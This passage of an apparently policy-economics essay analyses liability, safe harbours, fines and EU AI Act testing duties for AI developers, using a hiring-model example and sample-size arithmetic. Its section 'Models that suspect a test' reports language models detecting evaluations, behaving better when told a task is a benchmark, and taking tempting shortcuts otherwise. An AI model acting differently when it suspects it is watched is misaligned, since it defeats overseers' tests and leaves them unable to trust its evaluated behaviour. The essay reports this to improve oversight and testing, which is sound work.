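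The most careful economic case for safe harbours concerns products that lawsuits drive off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model firms that decide whether to enter a market and whether to take a precaution. Unsafe firms need the precaution, but it would waste safe firms' money. After an accident, the court can see whether the firm took the precaution but sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed it. Some safe firms therefore pay damages they should not owe, and others stay out of the market because of that risk.

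Court errors alone do not justify regulation in this model. If a firm earns everything its product is worth to society, strict liability for the full harm leads to the right decisions, however badly courts judge the need for precautions. Regulation can be justified only if the product is worth more to society than to its maker, as a vaccine is. A regulator that can accurately judge firms in advance can then reassure the safe ones by reducing the damages they might owe.

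The regulator may wrongly classify an unsafe firm as safe. Protecting firms classified as safe from all damages is right only if society would want such a firm to operate even without the precaution. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think this may be true of vaccines or treatments for the terminally ill, but not of aircraft maintenance. They conclude that full protection "should be quite rare".

In this model, the protection applies to a firm that skipped the precaution because the regulator had cleared it. A firm that took the precaution owes nothing anyway, because liability in the model is based on negligence. The equivalent AI developer would be one that did not test because a regulator had placed it in a low-risk category. For a developer that did run the required test, a safe harbour matters mainly under strict liability, or where a court might find the test inadequate.

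The criterion is easy to misuse, as the hiring model in the screening example shows. An untested version has a 25% chance of causing EUR 6 million of harm, which averages EUR 1.5 million, or EUR 1.50 per applicant. A tool that saves employers from reading a million applications could easily be worth more than that. Society might therefore want even an untested version, which seems to justify full protection.

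But most of that value goes to the employers and to the software company they pay, so it isn't clear why the market would supply too little hiring software. The model also assumes that every accident leads to a suit. The company in the screening example expects to pay only EUR 7,500 per release, which will not keep it out of the market. A safe harbour would start to matter only if somebody pooled the victims' claims, and it would then protect the company from liability that might have given it a reason to do more than the minimum.

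### Can a low standard make products less safe?

In Shavell's model, one firm builds the product. Several firms often contribute to an AI product, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low standard can do harm in such cases. In the paper's model, the developer of a general-purpose AI system first raises its safety to some level. A second firm, which adapts the system to one use, can then raise its safety further. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms split in proportions agreed in advance. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

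In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level. The firms split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose now that the law requires the second firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.4. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer can do nothing and rely on the law to make the second firm add the whole 0.4. The second firm still makes a profit of 0.04, so it stays in business, and the developer earns 0.2, a little more than before. With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 on the second firm alone lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such range exists however the two firms split the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

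Rules for both firms can increase both safety and profits. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, each firm earns 0.25, more than without regulation, and safety doubles. The firms could not reach this outcome by agreement alone, because once the developer has done its part, the second firm gains by doing less than it promised.

Tsoy models competing firms that build on one provider's language model and finds that a minimum standard for either the firms or the provider never backfires by reducing total investment in safety. A very strict standard can still make the firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining.

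The order in which firms invest and negotiate probably matters too. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firms agree on the split before anyone invests, so a developer that cuts its safety work keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so a provider that leaves more work to its customers can only charge them a lower fee. If so, the danger is greatest where customers sign long contracts before they can judge the model. Tsoy's result also assumes perfect enforcement and covers only everyday errors, which more training data can reduce, but most hidden failures in scoring models are everyday errors.

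The two models give consistent results for rules that cover the developer. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the developer never lowers total safety investment, and in the simulations by Laufer and colleagues, regulating the developer alone raised safety slightly. The results conflict only for weak rules that apply solely to downstream firms. A legislature that wants to follow Shavell and set a low standard can avoid this conflict by applying the standard to the developer too.

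Backfiring is much less of a concern for a truly hidden failure. Laufer and colleagues prove that a standard can't backfire if it is at least as high as the safety level the market reaches without it. A standard can backfire only if the developer was already investing in safety because it was profitable. Customers won't pay extra to avoid a fault that nobody can see, so the market level is close to zero and even a weak standard is an improvement. A rule for deployers alone would have a simpler weakness, which is that deployers can't repair the model. A supermarket chain can compare how a hiring tool ranks men and women among its own applicants, but if it finds a difference, it can only complain to the developer or stop using the tool.

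## Making developers look for failures rather than avoid finding them

In Shavell's 1983 model, firms spend money on care, and each extra dollar makes an accident less likely. Testing the hiring model doesn't change it, but helps the software company decide whether to spend EUR 200,000 on a repair. The result is valuable only if the company gets it in time and would act on it. A rule may therefore give a company good reason to be careful without giving it any reason to test its model.

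### When liability makes a test worth buying

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied firms that don't know how dangerous their activity is but can pay to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarize his result: under strict liability, firms buy the right amount of information and then take the right care. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes also keeps everything that the information saves. In the screening example, a company that had to compensate every victim would gain an average of EUR 1.16 million from the test, before subtracting the test's cost, which is the same as society's gain.

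A negligence rule can make information too valuable to firms. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, found that firms under this rule buy too much advice about their future liability, because it shows them the least care they can take without being liable.

In Shavell's 1983 example, a firm could do either $10,000 or $100,000 of harm, with equal probability, and can learn which. The right amount to spend on care is $69 in the first case, $92 in the second and $86 if the firm doesn't know. Under strict liability, knowing saves the firm about $5.50 on average, which is also what it saves society. Under negligence, a firm that doesn't know does best to spend $92 every time, because no court can then find it negligent. A firm that knows can spend only $69 when the possible harm is $10,000 and still owe nothing. Knowing therefore saves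 the firm $11.50 on average, but it saves society only about $7, because victims bear the extra risk when the firm cuts its care to $69.

Kaplow and Shavell also found that, under both rules, firms buy too much advice about the mistakes courts are likely to make. A developer that pays to learn which test certificates impress judges is buying similar advice, which does not benefit applicants.

A negligence rule can also make information worthless to a firm. Shavell compared rules based only on the care a firm took with rules based also on whether it informed itself, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that his conclusion depended on such differences. If a court asks only whether a software company repaired the faults it knew about, a company that never tests will always win.

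These results assume that a firm can get a conclusive answer for a fixed price. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reviews work that drops this assumption. Friehe and Schulte (2017) found inefficiencies when a firm may fail to get definitive evidence. Requate and colleagues (2023) found that strict liability may do better when firms can improve their knowledge over time.

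An imperfect test can't by itself make a company value testing differently than society does. The test in the screening example misses one fault in five, yet a company that paid for all the harm would still value it at exactly what it is worth to society. A gap between the two values must have another cause, such as the company's limited assets or a product that is worth more to society than to its maker. Even over time, a developer of hiring software learns little from the software's use about the applicants it wrongly rejects.

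Insurance can also weaken the incentive to look for failures. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model a risk-averse injurer that doesn't know whether its activity is safe or dangerous. If the injurer stays ignorant, it can insure at a premium that reflects the average danger. If it finds out, it can choose its care better, but it risks having to pay a higher premium. That risk can outweigh the benefit of better-chosen care, so the injurer would refuse the information even for free. This effect should be small in the screening example, where a company that finds the fault can remove it for EUR 200,000. It would matter more if the only remedy were to give up the product.

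### Why a developer may prefer not to know

A company that finds a fault can no longer claim it didn't know. A claimant or regulator may ask to see its report on the fault, and the company may have a duty to warn its customers. The CFPB took its count of the people affected by the Equifax error from Equifax's own analysis. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, observe that drug makers rarely face liability unless someone shows that they withheld information. Merck lost in the litigation over its painkiller Vioxx because its warnings to doctors did not fully reflect what it had learned about the drug's heart risks.

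Suppose in the screening example a court awards ten times the loss if the company knew about the fault and released the model anyway. Victims still sue one by one, so an unknown fault costs the company EUR 30,000 and a known one EUR 300,000. The higher award is meant to make the company repair any fault it knows about, and here it does, because a repair costs EUR 200,000.

Before the test, however, the same award discourages the company from testing. If the test finds a fault, the company's bill rises from EUR 30,000 to EUR 200,000. This happens in one release out of five, so testing costs the company an average of EUR 34,000 on top of the price of the test, and it would refuse even a free one. Without the higher award, a free test would do the company no harm, because it could ignore the result.

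A smaller increase is worse. If the court only triples the award, a known fault costs the company EUR 90,000, which is still less than the repair. The company leaves the fault in place and still has a reason not to look for others. The award has to rise almost sevenfold before the company makes any repairs.

A company that already won't pay EUR 400,000 for a test is no less likely to run it because of a further EUR 34,000. The higher award instead discourages cheap tests, such as comparing how the model ranks men and women in data the company already holds. But it also makes the company repair faults found without a test, for instance by an employee who stumbles on one. Which effect is larger depends on how many faults are found that way, and nobody seems to know.

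The company stops preferring ignorance once it expects to pay for more than 3.3% of the harm, because the repair then costs less than its share of the harm. Between 3.3% and 37%, it would like to know about the fault, but not enough to spend EUR 400,000 finding out. A more expensive repair widens the range in which the company prefers not to know. If it had to collect new data and retrain the model for EUR 3 million, it would prefer not to know at any share below 50%, even though the repair would prevent EUR 6 million of harm.

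The incentive not to look for failures is strongest when the model is already in use. Suppose the company tests an update a year after the first release and finds a fault that was there from the start. It has to tell the 20,000 people it has harmed, and one in ten of them sues and wins. The company pays them EUR 600,000 and spends another EUR 200,000 on the repair. If it hadn't looked, it would have expected to pay EUR 30,000 for the past year and EUR 30,000 for the next, so finding the fault costs it EUR 740,000 more.

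### Fines and bans after release

A regulator could try to encourage developers to look for failures by investigating models after release and punishing the developers of harmful ones. Figueroa and colleagues show that this can instead remove the incentive to look. In their model, a firm divides a fixed budget between developing a product and looking for the harm it might do. Spending more on looking makes the firm more likely to learn how large the harm would be, but less likely to complete the product. Whatever it learns becomes public.

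The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product, or allow it and fine the firm up to its entire profit. If it doesn't know the harm, it can investigate at a cost or try to ban the product without proof, but it can't impose a fine. Because it cares about consumers and ignores profits, it tends to be too cautious.

Figueroa and colleagues work out which fines, budgets and banning powers would correct this bias, and prove that under any such rules the firm spends nothing on looking for harm. If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value, an efficient regulator leaves a product of unknown harm on the market, so a firm that reveals the harm gains nothing and risks a fine. If the expected harm is larger, the regulator bans the product unless somebody shows that the harm is small enough, so the firm might look for evidence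 to avoid the ban. But in this case, the regulator investigates as much as it should only if it can take the firm's whole profit as a fine, so the firm earns nothing whether or not it finds the evidence.

There is an exception if the expected harm exceeds what consumers gain from the product. In that case, a legislature can make the regulator less effective by limiting its budget, capping its fines and letting it ban products without proof. The firm then looks for evidence to prevent an unjustified ban, and it keeps some profit if it succeeds.

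Figueroa and colleagues give a numerical example in which the product is worth 2, half of it to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.65, the best achievable rules lead the firm to spend 38% of its budget looking for failures, compared with an ideal of 43%. When the expected harm is 1.49, the ideal is still 40%, but the firm spends nothing on looking under the best achievable rules, because the loss from distorting the regulator's decisions would exceed the gain. If the expected harm is below what consumers gain, no combination of these tools makes the firm look.

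Hiring software probably belongs in that last group, since employers' gains from even an untested model could easily exceed its expected harm. Yet Figueroa and colleagues place digital platforms among the industries in which firms should do the investigating, because looking for harm takes little away from development and is expensive for regulators.

Their result is less discouraging for faults that a developer can repair. They were considering products such as asbestos and lead paint, which a maker can't easily change once it knows the harm. The software company can test before release, repair the fault and avoid the fine. If the regulator finds one in ten of the faults that are released, a fine of about EUR 22 million will lead the company to test, but that is nearly four times the harm and more than a start-up could pay.

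Competition reduces what each firm spends on looking for harm, because spending the money on development instead would help it win the market. In another example from Figueroa and colleagues, a firm without rivals would spend 47.5% of its budget on looking. Two rivals each spend nothing on it if the one that spends more on development almost always wins. If luck has a large enough effect on who wins, each spends 29%, and the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is 50%, slightly more than without competition.

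That last figure relies on the assumption that either firm's findings reveal the harm of the winning product. This is reasonable if both firms use the same chemical, but much less so for two hiring models, since one company's test can't reveal a swapped formula in the other's software. For faults of that kind, competition would mean less testing of each model.

### Testing before release and withdrawal afterwards

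Henry and colleagues ask how long a firm should keep testing a product. In their model, the product is either good or bad for society, and the firm earns the same from it either way. Before release, the firm pays for evidence, which is public, and decides at each moment whether to keep testing, give up or release the product. After release, evidence keeps arriving for free, and the firm or a regulator can withdraw the product. Without rules, the firm would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

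Liability charges a firm for every period that its bad product stays on the market. If the firm earns everything a good product is worth to society, a charge equal to the full harm leads it to make the right decisions at every stage. If other people share the benefit, the best charge is less than the full harm.

Suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society, of which the firm earns 6, and a bad one costs society 20 a year. Full liability for a bad product would be a charge of 26 a year, which turns the firm's profit of 6 into a loss of 20. A charge of 18 leaves it with a loss of 12. The firm then gets 60% of society's gain from a good product and bears 60% of its loss from a bad one, so it withdraws the product at the right moment. But it pays for all of the testing and gets only 60% of the benefit, so it gives up too early on doubtful products and releases promising ones too soon.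 Henry and colleagues find that the charge should be lower than this proportional charge if the product looks doubtful from the start, to keep the firm testing, and higher if it looks promising, to delay release.

A withdrawal order can take a product off the market just as early as liability would, but the firm keeps its earnings up to that point. It is therefore willing to go on testing a doubtful product for longer than it would under liability and, if testing is cheap, to release it sooner.

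If a regulator controls both release and withdrawal, Henry and colleagues would remove liability altogether once enough of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. Vaccines are an example, and several governments promised to indemnify the makers of Covid-19 vaccines. When less of the benefit goes to others, Henry and colleagues would keep liability, but only to stop firms from spending too much on testing poor products in the hope of approval.

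Hidden failures pose the opposite problem, but the criterion is still useful. Outsiders gain little from software used in hiring, so its developer should stay liable under both this test and the one that Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose for safe harbours.

The assumption that evidence keeps arriving after release is harder to accept. OxRec was in use for about seven years before the Inspectorate reported that its formulas were wrong. If nobody learns anything from a product's use, the power to withdraw it achieves little, and almost all the learning has to happen before release.

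The same assumption matters in Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. In their model, the regulator learns whether an activity is harmful only once it is under way. If the activity is easy to undo, the regulator should sometimes allow it even when it expects harm on average, because it can stop the activity if it proves harmful. Software is often easy to undo, since a developer can restore the previous version, but this would support releasing first and reviewing later only if the truth comes out after release. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that a firm may deliberately make its activity harder to undo, and suggest that Facebook's integration with WhatsApp made a possible break-up harder.

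### Comparing the remedies

A legislature can punish developers that don't test, or it can try to make finding a fault less costly for those that do. The table shows the software company's average cost per release, in euros, when victims sue one by one.

| Rule | Skip the test | Test, but leave any fault in place | Test and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages only | 7,500 | 407,500 | 441,500 |
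| Tenfold award for known faults | 7,500 | 461,500 | 441,500 |
| EUR 5 million fine for skipping the test, with a 10% chance of inspection | 507,500 | 407,500 | 441,500 |
| Both the fine and the tenfold award | 507,500 | 461,500 | 441,500 |

Testing and repairing is the cheapest option only in the last row. With only the fine, the company runs the test but ignores the result, and with only the higher award, it doesn't run the test. Together they work because the company can't avoid learning about the fault, and leaving a known fault in place costs more than repairing it.

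With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine for a missing test has to exceed EUR 4.34 million. That is a lot for a missing test, but far less than the EUR 22 million fine, at the same odds, for faults that a regulator discovers after release. A missing test is also much easier to prove than a fault.

The rule's weak point is what counts as a test. Suppose the company can satisfy the inspector with a EUR 10,000 test that never finds anything. Its cost per release is then EUR 17,500, and it will never have a known fault to repair. Unless the rule specifies the test well, a developer that cares only about money should choose this one.

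Lower sanctions for developers that find and report a fault reward honesty, but they are mainly useful for faults that developers come across anyway, and only alongside a heavy penalty for concealment. Reducing a penalty does not fund a EUR 400,000 test, and a regulator cannot waive what the developer owes victims. In the example of the fault found after a year, the company pays past victims EUR 600,000 if it reports the fault and expects to pay EUR 30,000 if it keeps quiet. Even if the regulator charges nothing for reported faults and discovers one in ten hidden ones, the fine for hiding a fault has to exceed EUR 5.7 million before reporting is cheaper.

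Another option is to protect test records, so that claimants can't use them in court. This removes the EUR 34,000 penalty for looking for failures, but it also removes the threat that made the company repair known faults. With protection, the last row of the table would become the same as the third, where the company tests but repairs nothing. Protection could work if a regulator still saw the records and could order repairs. But victims would lose what is often their best evidence, and they already win too few cases.

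Protection does the least harm when it covers faults that the developer found and repaired before release, because those faults have no victims. A developer might still worry about a record of them, because if a similar fault were later missed, the record could show that the company knew to expect that kind of fault.

Compulsory disclosure can discourage firms from looking for failures. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule that makes firms publish what they know about their products' risks with one that lets them keep quiet. Firms are not liable for harm in the basic model, but consumers buy less of a product they think is risky. Under the voluntary rule, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may not have tested.

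Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. A firm earns 150 if consumers know the product is safe, 60 if they know it is risky, and 100 if they know that nobody has tested it. If disclosure is compulsory, a test raises the firm's average profit from 100 to 105, so the firm will pay up to 5 for it. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent firm earns perhaps 90, because consumers suspect that some silent firms are hiding bad results. A firm that tests then earns 150 if the product is safe and 90 if it is risky, since it can stay silent about a bad result. Its average profit is 120, so the test is worth 30. Firms whose test costs between 5 and 30 will therefore test only if they are allowed to hide a bad result.

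Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. The same holds under negligence, because firms take the required care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, the choice makes no difference, because consumers who are always compensated don't care about the risk.

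That last result does not apply to a company that pays for 0.5% of the harm. Buyers of hiring software also have little reason to mind a fault that rejects good applicants, so a developer that published the test result would lose fewer sales than in the model. Publication would therefore discourage testing less, but it would also put less pressure on the developer to repair the fault. Telling the applicants would increase that pressure, but would also give the developer more reason to avoid finding faults.

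A duty to disclose results can't discourage a test that the developer has to run anyway. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms learn about their products, it should also make them publish what they learn. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and their examples show how narrow a required test can be. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test the brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Likewise, a developer could meet a rule requiring it to compare how a hiring model treats men and women without finding that the model rejects good applicants over 50.

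## Specifying an assessment that can find the failure and be checked

The US bicycle rule specifies the brake test down to the weight of the rider. The AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of risky systems to test them before release but lets the developers decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

### What EU law requires before release

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that make a system "high-risk" and subject to the heaviest duties. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software among these uses, so the hiring model in the screening example would be high-risk.

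Under Article 9, the developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before release against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions for use. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing, record keeping and incident reporting.

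None of these articles sets a numerical requirement, so the software company could decide that wrongly rejecting 5% of applicants is acceptable, or 15%, and could test on 300 applicants or 30,000. Technical standards should eventually narrow these choices, but they are late.

Under Article 43, developers assess their own systems for every use on the Annex III list except biometrics. A developer confirms that its documents and quality system meet the requirements, signs a declaration and starts selling. Article 43 gives outside assessors a role only for biometric systems such as face recognition, and even then developers that follow the official standards can often do without them. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools.

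Two other assessments fall mainly on deployers. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA from whoever decides why and how to process the personal data, which for a hiring tool is usually the employer. The employer must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, and who will oversee it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, but not to a supermarket chain hiring staff.

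Neither article requires anyone to run the model on even one case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending package, lets a deployer copy parts of its DPIA into the rights assessment. This saves work, but the rights assessment will then have the same gaps as the DPIA.

| Duty | Who carries it out | Applies from | Who checks it before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management, accuracy and quality system (AI Act, Articles 9, 15 and 17) | Developer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Developer |
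| Conformity assessment (AI Act, Article 43) | Developer | In practice, the same dates | Developer, or an outside body for some biometric systems and many products |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Some deployers | 2 December 2027 | Deployer, which sends the result to the authority |
| Duties for general-purpose models (AI Act, Articles 53 and 55) | Developer of the model | 2 August 2025 | Developer |
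| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | Usually the deployer | 25 May 2018 | Deployer, which must consult the authority if a high risk remains |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The Commission wanted the new date to depend on when the standards were finished, while Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Until December 2027, the DPIA is therefore the only duty in the table that covers a hiring tool as such, and it falls on an employer that can't repair the model.

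Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A single sale before then exempts every later copy of the same model, so the software company could sell its first copy in November 2027 and never have to assess that model. The exemption also discourages large repairs, since a significant change triggers all the duties at once. Correcting a formula would probably not count as significant, but retraining the model on new data might. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, so a tool like OxRec would have to comply by then.

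The duties for general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products, already apply. Developers must document how they trained and tested the model and give the companies that build on it the information they need. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires these developers to name who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. This division makes sense for any assessment, because a product manager who owns the release date shouldn't also certify the test. But the code mainly concerns dangers such as weapons and loss of control, so a fault that costs job applicants EUR 300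 each is too small for it to cover.

### How many cases a test needs

If a model fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it handles n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%, so a developer that sees no failures in 3,000 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

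A small test can find a common fault. At the bank where 18% of applicants had wrong Equifax scores, running the old and new code on 16 randomly chosen files would have had a 95% chance of showing at least one difference. The testers would not have needed to know the correct scores, only that the two versions should agree.

The number of test searches needed grows quickly when a fault affects only a small group. The British face-matching algorithm wrongly returned a candidate in 5.5% of searches for Black subjects that should have found nobody. About 55 such searches would probably have exposed the problem. If only 3% of the test searches had involved Black subjects, the laboratory would have needed about 1,800 searches to include those 55. If the other 97% had involved white subjects, the overall error rate would have looked excellent, at about 0.2%.

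The table applies the same arithmetic to a hiring model that scores a million people a year. It assumes that the fault causes one wrong rejection per 1,000 people affected, that the model makes no other mistakes, and that each victim loses EUR 300.

| Who the fault affects | Wrong rejections a year | Harm a year | Applicants to test if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | EUR 300,000 | 3,000 |
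| A group that makes up 10% of applicants | 100 | EUR 30,000 | 30,000 |
| A group that makes up 1% of applicants | 10 | EUR 3,000 | 300,000 |

A developer that picks its test cases from the affected group needs only 3,000 cases in every row. But it has to know which group to pick, and if it checks many groups, some will pass by luck. To be 95% confident about 20 groups together, it needs about 6,000 cases from each, or 120,000 in total. The smaller the group, the less total harm the failure does, until the test is no longer worth its price. Rare failures in small groups justify large tests only where each failure does great damage, as a wrongful arrest does.

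Real hiring models make mistakes even when they work as intended, so a single wrong rejection doesn't prove there is a fault. Suppose the model in the screening example normally rejects 5% of applicants wrongly and the fault raises this to 7%, which accounts for the extra 20,000 people. The company needs to test about 1,000 applicants to have an 80% chance of telling 7% from 5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Several recruiters would have to judge each application independently to establish the right answer. At EUR 400 per application, this costs the EUR 400,000 given in the example.

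A fault that falls heavily on one group is much easier to detect with the same 1,000 applications if the results are broken down by group. Suppose all 20,000 extra victims are over 50, and that people over 50 make up a tenth of applicants. Their rate of wrong rejections rises from 5% to 25%. Among the 100 older applicants in the test, the recruiters would find about 25 wrong rejections instead of five, which is almost impossible to miss. The overall rate would rise only from 5% to 7%, and the test has a one-in-five chance of missing that. Breaking the results down by age costs almost nothing once the company has paid for the test, and it would have caught this fault when a comparison of men and women would not.

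Some of these breakdowns need data, such as ethnicity or health, that the GDPR normally forbids companies to process. Since July 2026, the European Union has allowed developers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data is adequate. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The arithmetic also requires the cases to be independent. If a developer makes 3,000 test applications by changing the names and dates on 30 real CVs, and the fault depends on the rest of the CV, it has effectively tested only 30 cases, so its upper bound is 10%, not 0.1%.

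A subtler problem is that a developer can repeat the assessment until a version passes. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. A developer that tests ten such versions, planning to release the first to pass, has a 40% chance of finding one. The certificate for that version would look the same as one from a single test, so an inspector needs to see every run, not just the last.

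### Faults that appear only in use

The people and settings a developer tests may differ from those a deployer has. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 4% of applicants with domestic qualifications and 15% of those with foreign ones. If 5% of the test cases have foreign qualifications, the overall rate of wrongful rejection is 4.6%. At an employer where 40% of applicants have foreign qualifications, the same model's rate is 8.4%. An employer can work this out before buying if it has the two separate rates, but not from the 4.6% alone.

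Settings matter in the same way. Many employers read only the highest-scoring applications, so an error of a few points hurts only people close to the cut-off. A test at a cut-off that lets through half of all applicants may reveal little about the errors that matter to an employer that reads only the top 2%. The developer could test across the range of cut-offs it allows, or forbid the ones it hasn't tested.

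The OxRec errors arose in software that the original developers had no part in, so no test of theirs could have found them. The AI Act deals with this partly by shifting the duty of assessment to any company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one. That company becomes the provider, and under the 2026 package the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, or risk a fine. This helps the new provider run its tests, but it also gives the original provider another reason not to discover failure modes. The original provider doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and many will presumably do so.

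### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a simple scoring formula, a large language model may give different answers in a test than in use, and a hiring tool built on one could share this problem. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

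In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic, considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

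A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence made little difference to the model's predecessor, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

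If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, those runs are no evidence of how it behaves in use. In the worst case, where this is true of all of the 96%, 3,000 runs without a failure count as only 120, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Bad results still count in full. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which investigated an incident in the institute's own testing, recommends that testers treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought it was in a simulation.

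Realistic test cases reduce the problem. A developer of hiring software can use real past applications, which contain no hint of a test. Realistic tests are much harder to build for an AI agent that works for hours on other people's computers. Anthropic gave one such model a 24-hour review before wide use inside the company, and the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues from this case that testing before release remains necessary, but that most of the effort should move to gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling.

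### Recognising an empty assessment

An inspector who can't rerun a test can still look for signs that the developer chose an empty one, like the EUR 10,000 test that never finds anything:

- The report gives one overall error rate and no results for subgroups. The AI Act's list of required documents includes the system's accuracy for the groups on which the developer intends it to be used.
- No document from before the test states what failure rate would have stopped the release. This breaches Article 9.
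- The developer tested a different version from the one on sale.
- The report leaves out how many cases the developer ran, how it chose them, or how many earlier versions failed.
- The developer changed nothing as a result.

The last sign is weak evidence about a single release but stronger evidence over many. In the screening example, an honest test finds a fault only one time in five, so four out of five honest reports lead to no change. An honest tester has an 11% chance of finding nothing in ten releases and a 3.5% chance in 15. An authority that reads 100 assessments of similar models should see about 20 repairs. If it sees two, either faults are much rarer than it thought or most of the tests are empty.

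A more direct check is to plant faults. An inspector chooses ten faults, an engineer who isn't running the test puts each into a separate copy of the model, and the developer's test has to find them. A test that catches 80% of faults will find at least five of the ten more than 99% of the time, while the EUR 10,000 test will find none. The inspector has to choose the faults, because the developer would choose easy ones. This works only for faults that somebody can imagine, such as swapped formulas or a wrong date.

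### The penalty for a missing assessment

Suppose an authority inspects 5% of releases and fines any developer that has no assessment. Skipping the test saves the software company EUR 400,000, so the fine alone makes the test worthwhile only if it exceeds EUR 400,000 ÷ 0.05 = EUR 8 million. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of victims, the chance that they find out or the amount that courts award, so the fine works even if nobody notices any harm.

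The EUR 8 million covers only the test. For a company that also repairs what it finds, the earlier threshold of EUR 4.34 million at a 10% inspection rate doubles to EUR 8.68 million. The company still needs a separate reason to act on the result.

The AI Act allows fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for these breaches, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, and the 2026 package extended this to somewhat larger companies, as Cuatrecasas notes. This changes how often the authority has to inspect:

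| Company | Highest possible fine | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of EUR 50 million, lower limit | EUR 1.5 million | 27% |
| Turnover of EUR 150 million, lower limit | EUR 4.5 million | 9% |
| Large company with turnover below EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | 2.7% |

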